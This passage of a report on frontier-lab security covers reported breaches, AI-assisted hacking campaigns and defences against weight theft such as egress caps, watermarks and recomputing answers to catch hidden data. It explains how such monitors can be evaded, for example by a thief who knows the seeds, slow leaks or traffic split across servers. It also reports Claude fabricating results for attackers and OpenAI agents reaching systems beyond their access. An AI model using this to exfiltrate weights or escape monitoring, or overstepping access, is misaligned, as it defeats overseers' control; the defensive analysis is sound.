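Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to that account, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The stolen details were closer to algorithmic insight than to model weights, but outsiders cannot judge their value because OpenAI has not published the messages.

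OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, argued in a memo to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security. Aschenbrenner was warning about what a state could do, which is not evidence that a state carried out this breach. The view that the hacker had no government ties is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company has not released the evidence behind it.

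Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining a copy of it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The Next Web, summarising a Bloomberg story of 21 April 2026, reported that members of a private chat group interested in unreleased models gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. They apparently guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data.

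The group therefore got in through two ordinary weaknesses, a vendor's access and a predictable address. It reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of any wider impact. The evidence that outsiders used Mythos is fairly good, but the claim that they did nothing harmful with it comes mostly from the group itself.

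Accounts differ on when the reported unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model began. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* gives 7 April, the day the model was announced. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, gives February but also says the access happened on the day of the model's debut, which was in April, so February is probably a mistake.

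### Labs that accuse each other

Some other public allegations come from rival companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain source code and business secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not point to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a revised one.

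Such suits are weak evidence that a theft took place. A company can file one partly to discourage its engineers from leaving, and an engineer who takes files may never show them to the next employer. The suits are better evidence of where labs think they are vulnerable. Researchers move between a handful of competing firms, and even courts find it hard to separate a person's general expertise from a former employer's secrets.

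### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

None of these cases involves proven direction by a state, and none involves the weights of a closed frontier model. Either no one has stolen such weights, or the victim has not noticed the theft or has not disclosed it. The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against a theft if thefts are likely to become public. If a lab has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a theft, and a theft it notices has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, 90 per cent of thefts would stay secret. Someone who initially put the chance of a theft at 50 per cent would still put it at about 47 per cent after seeing no reports. If the chances of noticing a theft and of it then becoming public were both 90 per cent, that estimate would fall to about 16 per cent.

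Those numbers are invented, but the known cases suggest that the true ones are closer to the first pair. Google overlooked Ding's uploads for more than a year. OpenAI noticed its intruder but didn't tell the public, and the story came out more than a year later. The Mythos group revealed itself by talking to a journalist, and whoever leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model posted the files publicly. An intelligence service would do neither, so the public record is bound to overrepresent careless or boastful culprits relative to professional ones.

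There are also reasons to think that no theft has occurred. A weights file is large and awkward to move. A state can use strong open-weight models for free, and developers can distill closed ones, so the extra benefit of stealing a model may not have justified the risk. According to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing that leading AI researchers consistently gave him two explanations for China's rapid progress: distillation and access to American computing power. The absence of stolen weights from their explanations is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies have built their products on stolen models, but it does not rule out that a spy agency kept a stolen copy for its own hackers.

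Another witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, told the same hearing that the United States could not protect its model weights if China decided to steal them. Mahmood was describing a vulnerability, though people sometimes read such statements as hints that a theft has already happened. The House report of November 2026 has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it publishes, but the annex's existence does not prove that any weights were stolen.

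On balance, the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, and there is no positive evidence that anyone has taken them. A lab could get better evidence by hiring a team to try to copy its weights without telling the staff who monitor its network. Years without an alarm would be good evidence of safety if the monitors caught nearly every attempt, but almost no evidence if they usually missed the team. Independent investigators could also search old access and network logs for unexplained copying, provided the lab had kept the logs and no intruder had altered them.

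Watermarks could tie a model found on someone else's machines to the lab that trained it, but only if the thief lets others see the model and has not removed the mark. An indictment or a declassified intelligence finding could settle a particular case.

Disclosure is easier to change than detection. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they detect Chinese espionage, whether they can stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have policies for notifying the government of threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The answers would mostly describe procedures. It would be more informative if each lab confidentially reported every suspected theft to a government body that published a yearly count. If the labs had also done well in unannounced tests, a count of zero would be much stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred than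 the current lack of disclosure.

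## How AI changes espionage against the labs

When RAND's experts scored attackers in 2024, a shortage of skilled hackers limited what most attackers could do. AI-enabled espionage is spying in which AI models do work that skilled people used to do, such as mapping a network, writing attack code or sorting stolen files. This can make each operation cheaper, because fewer people have to work on it, and can find more software flaws, which gives attackers more ways in. It can also let a weak attacker do what only a strong one could do before.

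An attacker may get only some of these benefits. A state agency with hundreds of hackers learns little from a model that only matches its staff's skill, but can use it to run more operations at once. A lone criminal with the same model may gain new abilities.

### A Chinese campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

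The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which included looking for flaws, trying stolen passwords and picking out valuable data. People approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

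Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. But he also said, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that people built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and that this was the hardest part. The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers tactical work, so it seems to exclude the work of building that software.

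Other specialists doubted how much the case proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could check, and that existing tools could already do what it described. Anthropic said it had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber defence agency CISA, said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) found many in the industry underwhelmed for the same reason. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested they wanted to be noticed.

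These objections mainly concern whether Claude gave the group new abilities, and Anthropic's account contains little evidence that it did. The evidence that Claude saved labour is stronger, although it comes only from Anthropic, which sells the model and holds all the logs. The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not released. The evidence it has disclosed includes overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and activity that ran from nine to six, with none at weekends.

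Attackers may now need less human help. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* mentions an August 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which China-linked hackers reportedly used AI to carry out every stage autonomously.

### Weaker attackers, larger campaigns

Evidence that AI helps weaker attackers has grown since that first campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In one case, a Chinese-speaking group whose operators included at least two undergraduates targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment within a month.

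In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel-booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed, but did steal customers' credentials for AI services from a vendor.

Some of the people who now break into companies have very little skill. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a novice who breached 14 organisations with AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on a computer. Security researchers at OALABS recovered the novice's files and found enough in them to identify the person and trace them to Addis Ababa. The agents made up for the novice's lack of hacking skill but did not stop the novice from leaving identifying evidence, and staying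 hidden matters more to a spy than to a thief who wants quick money.

Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how often novices succeed. It also sees only what people do with Claude, so a state that runs its own model or an open-weight one would not appear in its logs. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases probably understate what an attacker with the best available model could do.

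### What Mythos added

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but an online group used it anyway. The model raised the question of whether AI had suddenly become much better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers this question separately for finding flaws in software and for exploiting them, both of which an attack requires. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the software do something its owner does not want.

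Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model tested completed it.

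The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, and the monthly number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that would look for flaws in their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose developers had already checked it with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

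Once a software flaw is public, a capable model can help attackers exploit it sooner, which gives labs less time to install a fix. It would be worse if models became much better at finding new flaws, because that would also endanger labs that install every fix immediately.

Simulated networks are also easier targets than a real lab should be. Quinn reported in Digit, a technology site, that the AI Security Institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Three months later, people used a different Claude model to help them get into a company that should have had well-defended systems.

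### How three researchers reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in September, and Mint reprinted the report as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

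On 23 July the researchers found a flaw in software from Discourse, the company that hosts OpenAI's community forum. Claude Opus 4.8 could not turn the flaw into a working attack, but Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released that evening, had done so by the next day. That flaw and a second weakness, on OpenAI's side, let the researchers into the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI employees. One employee had connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the company's private code repository, so the researchers could reach the repository too. They proved this by proposing a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped and reported what they had found.

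People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds a large share of the company's algorithmic secrets but is not thought to hold model weights. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the researchers did not read the source code or test how much further they could go. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about the repository. The company fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report, according to Tom's Hardware. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that it paid the researchers $6,500.

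The intrusion took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three hackers, told CBS News in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that it would have taken two to three months without Claude. That would be a speed-up of at least twentyfold, but it is one person's guess, and a security start-up benefits from an impressive story. The contrast between the two Claude models is better evidence, because the same team worked on the same flaw and within about a day the new model had succeeded where the old one had failed.

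The case does not show that a novice could have done this. Pedhapati says the team had previously hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft products. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* points out that people directed the work throughout and that the result depended on their expertise. The team also had a special version of Claude that Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. This restriction is less of a barrier than it sounds, since the security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that criminals sell access to such accounts for as little as $800.

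It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have noticed a thief who kept going. The intrusion was part of a two-month project in which Hacktron tried the same kind of flaw on several large companies. In TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude*, the researchers say they know of only one company, Shopify, that detected them. If such intrusions usually go undetected, the absence of reported thefts from AI labs is even weaker evidence that the labs are secure.

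### What becomes of grades set in 2024

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI use over the two months. Excluding the researchers' pay, the operation fell well within the $10,000 that RAND allows for OC2, the grade for individual professional hackers. The team's size and experience put it nearer OC3, the grade for criminal groups. Either way, a small, cheap operation reached research secrets at a frontier lab that a foreign state would very much want.

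AI mostly affects RAND's grades of operational capacity by reducing the people and time an operation needs. If Klein is right that one operator with Claude could do the work of about ten people, a ten-person criminal gang could do the work of a hundred, the headcount RAND gives for OC4, the grade for leading state-sponsored groups. That comparison is crude, because ten operators would get in each other's way and would still have to check the models' work for mistakes. But it suggests that skilled labour separates the gang's grade from OC4 less clearly than it did in 2024.

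AI still cannot give a gang a state's legal cover, its power to intercept communications, or an agent placed in a company years ago. AI has therefore probably made RAND's scores for OC1 to OC3 too low for software flaws, stolen credentials and badly protected copies, but it may have had little effect on how accurate they are for physical break-ins and bribery. RAND's experts also disagreed over whether states hold large numbers of zero-days. Large stockpiles seem more plausible if a group that includes students can find a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of those will turn out to be useless, but a state could run the same search with far more computing power.

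AI also helps stronger attackers, mostly by letting them make more attempts. If the same staff can make ten independent attempts on a well-defended lab instead of one, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the lab noticed an early attempt and blocked the later ones, so the benefit of making more attempts depends heavily on how good the lab's monitoring is.

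The grades are still useful for describing how strong an attack is, but the list of who can mount one is out of date. A lab that planned in 2024 to withstand criminals but not states should now expect some criminals to exceed what RAND meant by OC3, and new expert scoring would help it judge by how much.

### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The security company Palo Alto Networks said in a statement cited by Epoch AI that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. The company and Cloudflare, which protects websites, both found that Mythos Preview could show how several minor flaws combine into a serious one, which helped them decide what to fix first.

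AI can also help with monitoring and investigation. Anthropic's staff used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the Chinese campaign of 2025. There is less public evidence on whether AI helps defenders catch intruders during an attack. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index focuses on defence, and it tests how well models write rules for detecting attacks.

One argument for optimism is that defenders get the best models first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could fix flaws in their own systems before others learned of them. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access.

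The argument should apply best to frontier labs, which can use their own models months before anyone else, but early access only helps a lab that spends time on security. OpenAI had that advantage in July 2026, and three outsiders using a rival's model still broke in. Afterwards, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence and had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". OpenAI probably had models that could have found at least some of those issues earlier, but had not assigned enough people to find and fix them.

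It also does little for a lab whose suppliers lack the same access. Hacktron got in through a forum provider's software, and Pedhapati noted that every company depends on other companies' code. Defenders outside the chosen group may have to use whatever they can get quickly. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff used a Chinese model to fight the intrusion. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf argued afterwards that defenders under attack need near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes", according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

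The head start that early access gives chosen defenders also depends on the labs keeping their models secure. A spy who stole the weights of an unreleased model would have it as early as those defenders, and could remove its safeguards. On the present evidence, early access favours large organisations that fix flaws quickly, but nobody has shown that it gives a lab a lasting advantage over a determined state.

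AI agents can also be insider threats. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a lab's own agents reached internal systems they were not meant to reach.

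## Copying the weights out: file size, bandwidth and detection

An intruder who reaches the weights, whether a person or an AI agent, still has to get them out of the lab. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so they take far longer to copy out than a small secret such as a password. A lab can slow the copying further with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the protected machines in a given time. This gives the lab more time to notice the theft and stop it.

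### How long a copy takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time = file size ÷ (compression ratio × usable bandwidth)

The compression ratio is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Usable bandwidth is how fast the thief can send data without hitting the cap or raising an alarm.

A model with two trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up 2 terabytes. Copying it out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Compressing the file fourfold would cut those times to 1.1 hours and 4.6 days. A security team that needs a day to spot an intrusion and shut it down would stop the theft in time only at the lower speed, with or without compression.

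Tighter caps on outbound data make copying the weights take much longer. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that sending out 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days without compression.

### Why a busy service is hard to cap

A lab could set a very low cap on the data leaving a machine that only stores weights, but the cap on machines that answer customers cannot be lower than the customers' traffic. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 2 terabytes in under six days. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. On those rough figures, a cap set at the level of customer traffic would delay a thief by only about a day.

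That is the worst case, because a thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity a lab needs for busy periods. If the cap on the million-token service were 50 per cent above average traffic, the thief could copy out 2 terabytes in about 12 days.

Labs could lower the cap by compressing the answers before they leave the protected machines and expanding them outside. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), and put the chance that it would be a useful line of defence at about 60 per cent, even without strong guarantees. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues report in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that the common program gzip shrinks most text to about a third of its size,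 while methods that use a language model's predictions can reach about a tenth. They shrank real chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent by adapting the model to the topic. If a lab could do as well across all its traffic, Rinberg's one day would become about 11 days.

More extreme methods change the answer. Asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible cut maths and coding answers to about 3 per cent of their size. In another method, a small model outside the barrier drafted an answer and improved it using ten yes-or-no replies from the large model, so only ten bits had to leave. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Customers who pay for the large model would probably not accept that, and Rinberg considers the method unready for commercial use.

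### What labs say about their limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to copy a model before being detected. It did not say how low the limits were at the time.

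The accompanying report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the controls as experimental, whereas many of the other new measures followed established practice. Setting them up had already forced the company to work out how data left its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. Anthropic also saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. The security standard behind these measures did not cover state attackers who specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

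OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a limit on where data can go rather than on how much can leave. OpenAI's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only those on an approved list. This would stop a thief from sending the weights straight to an unapproved server, but a cap on volume would still help against a thief who could misuse an approved connection.

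### How far a thief can shrink the file

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must still run fast, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy that needs weeks of repair. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file can be when a thief is willing to repair it. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a short list of typical patterns, then rebuilt the model and trained it further to recover its performance.

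The table shows their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Further training | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | None | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
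| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | None | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, which the researchers round up to 16-fold. Repairing the compressed model took about 0.01 per cent as much data as training the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had kept most of the model's knowledge.

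The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It had only a twentieth as much further training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more training. The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama-3-70B. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test what the compressed model could do, so the figure is weak evidence that a thief would get a useful model.

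Both tested models are also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, the near-frontier open-weight model, so a lab cannot assume that either result applies to its own model. A prudent lab would plan for about one bit per weight. At 1.15 bits, the two-trillion-weight model would be about 290 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. Even if the lab compressed the answers from its million-token service to a tenth of their size and lowered the bandwidth cap to match, a thief who could use the whole cap would need only about eight days to copy the model out. Compression shrinks the file by a smaller factor if the lab already stores the model compactly. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it only 3.5-fold.

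### What compression does to the odds

Brown and colleagues also modelled a slow theft through a public AI service. The attacker already controls the servers that hold the weights, but can get data out only by hiding it in answers to accounts the attacker also controls. They multiply the daily output per account by the number of accounts and the share of the output that can carry hidden data, then divide the compressed file size by the result to get the number of days the theft takes, T. If the lab has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

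One estimate is based on a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each and an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts. Each account produces ten pages of text a day, with hidden data making up a tenth of the output. Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days and, with a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, would succeed about once in 400 attempts. Compressing the file 32-fold would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83 per cent, but would probably damage the model noticeably.

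The result depends heavily on the daily chance of detection. If it were 1 per cent, the compressed theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. Assuming a fixed daily chance also favours faster thefts, because sending more data each day would probably make detection more likely. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect.

The kind of output affects the time a theft takes even more than compression does. Adding one image per account per day increases traffic 51-fold and cuts the time needed to steal the uncompressed weights from 6,000 days to 118. A lab can avoid much of this extra risk by generating images, speech and video on machines that do not hold the main model's weights, and by limiting the data that passes between those machines and the ones that do.

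### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One makes a model harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so they trained a small model further with a penalty for correlations between rows of its weights. This made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would hardly delay a thief who can shrink the file fourteenfold.

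Another defence is to keep changing the weights while a thief is copying them. Some changes to a neural network's weights cancel each other out, so its answers stay the same. If a server makes such changes regularly, pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. But researchers found that standard mathematics could undo much of this scrambling, and they recovered useful weights for a single layer with little extra training. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder. The method may slow some thieves down, but a lab should not rely on it to make stolen pieces useless.

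They considered a forensic watermark the most promising of the three. It hides a short code in the weights that records where and when the lab made a particular copy. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the lab can narrow down which server they came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

This was a mild test. A thief repairing a compressed model would probably train it for much longer, and Brown and colleagues themselves used between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They did not test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately. Watermarks require so few resources that they are worth using, but they help only after a theft, and only if someone finds the stolen weights.

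### Finding hidden data by recomputing answers

Steganography means hiding data in ordinary-looking material. A hijacked server could hide the weights in its answers by choosing between words that would each make sense. Karvonen had proposed using a second language model to flag improbable text, so that a lab would need to cap only the flagged part. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that a capable attacker can keep the text natural enough to pass such a filter. They therefore check whether the model would have produced that exact answer.

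A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server's software picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer every time. The lab logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If the original server chose words to carry hidden data, its answers will differ from the recomputed ones, however natural they look.

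Honest answers sometimes differ too, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software picks. In the researchers' experiments, rounding could have changed the choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens. Their method estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and the usual rounding errors, and flags tokens that rounding errors are unlikely to explain.

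The number of acceptable tokens at each point in an answer limits how much data a thief can hide there without being detected. If only one token is acceptable, the thief can hide nothing, and if two are acceptable, the thief can hide at most one bit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, researchers calculated that less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers could be hidden data. That would slow a thief down at least 200-fold, so copying out a 1-terabyte model through a service with 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

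A 200-day delay is about as long as the US lead over China, so a stolen model would have lost much of its value by the time the thief had the whole file. The calculation does not account for compression of the weights, however. If the 1-terabyte file held 16-bit weights and the thief could shrink it 14-fold, the delay would fall from 200 days to about two weeks. But the 200-fold figure assumes that the thief exploits every acceptable token perfectly, so a real theft would probably be slower.

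Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it. The trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, so it can typically check 3 to 10 times as many tokens as it could generate in the same time. It also needs to check only a sample. If a service sends 1 terabyte a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, and 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would pick up about 1,000 of those messages a day. The lab also needs to protect the trusted server and the logs from whoever took over the main servers, which may cost more than the checking.

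The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its introduction as 0.01 per cent. The difference matters a great deal because the method judges single tokens. If false alarms were independent, at a rate of 1 per cent an honest 500-token answer would almost certainly contain at least one, while at 0.01 per cent the chance would be only about 5 per cent.

### Combining weak evidence

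Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Across four models, the rule wrongly flagged at least 98 per cent of honest 250-answer sequences. It missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seeds, because that thief used only tokens the model rated highly. The 2025 paper left each lab to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so these results show that its method needs a better alarm rule, not that recomputing answers fails.

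To build such a rule, the three researchers first measured how often honest answers differ from recomputed ones, and by how much. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer. The multiplier is more than 1 if the answer looks more suspicious than honest traffic usually does, and 1 or less otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever sets it off is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs, provided that the prompts, model and software stay like those used for the original measurements.

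With this rule, the monitor caught the thief who lacked the seeds in all 1,000 simulated attacks on each model, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seeds could make the changes look more like rounding errors. The monitor caught some of these attacks but missed others, including one on Qwen3-30B-A3B that leaked about 0.03 bits per token and went unnoticed for 250 answers. Keeping the seeds secret from anyone who compromises the servers therefore helps, but it may be hard because the servers need the seeds to produce answers.

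A leak that slow is a poor way to steal a large model. Even if a thief used every answer from a service producing a million tokens a second, leaking the 290-gigabyte compressed file would take more than two years. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

Egress limits and recomputed answers protect the connection to customers. A thief in a shared data centre might instead read the weights directly from a chip's memory or from the link between a chip and its host computer. AI software usually stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a program of the same name that scatters the blocks and can periodically move them again.

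The researchers rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from unprotected copied memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. CloakLM did not slow the model's answers, but loading a model took about a second longer per gigabyte. The method is meant to make theft harder, not impossible, and it does not help if an attacker controls the host computer and can see where each block is stored. It therefore protects against a malicious customer sharing a rented data centre, but not against the hijacked server that Rinberg and colleagues had in mind. It can work alongside confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data isolated while a machine processes it.

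### Ways around a limit

An egress limit protects only the connections it covers. Someone who can copy the weights onto a 2-terabyte drive can carry them out in a pocket without using the network. Greenblatt's proposal excludes this kind of theft, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that no one steals hardware or uses side channels such as power consumption. Limits on the main servers also do not protect a forgotten copy elsewhere, and an administrator who can raise the limit can defeat it. A lab also needs physical security, an inventory of its copies and a rule that no one may change the limit alone.

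A limit also has to apply to all of a lab's servers together. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server's share of a 2-terabyte model would be 200 megabytes, so every server could stay under its own cap while the whole model left within minutes. Monitoring can stop this only if it adds up traffic across the lab quickly enough to cut off the transfer.

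A password, an encryption key or a written account of a training method takes up such a tiny fraction of a normal day's traffic that someone could copy it out under almost any limit on outbound data. A lab therefore has to protect such secrets mainly by controlling who can see them.

Finally, none of these measures can detect a customer training a rival model on genuine answers. The answers contain no hidden data, and recomputing them on a trusted server would show nothing wrong.

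## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. It lets a company copy part of the teacher's ability without access to its weights.

### How the student learns

The student's developer starts with a large set of prompts focused on the skills it wants, such as fixing software. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, like code that does not run. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time.

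Training raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens, by lowering a quantity called the loss:

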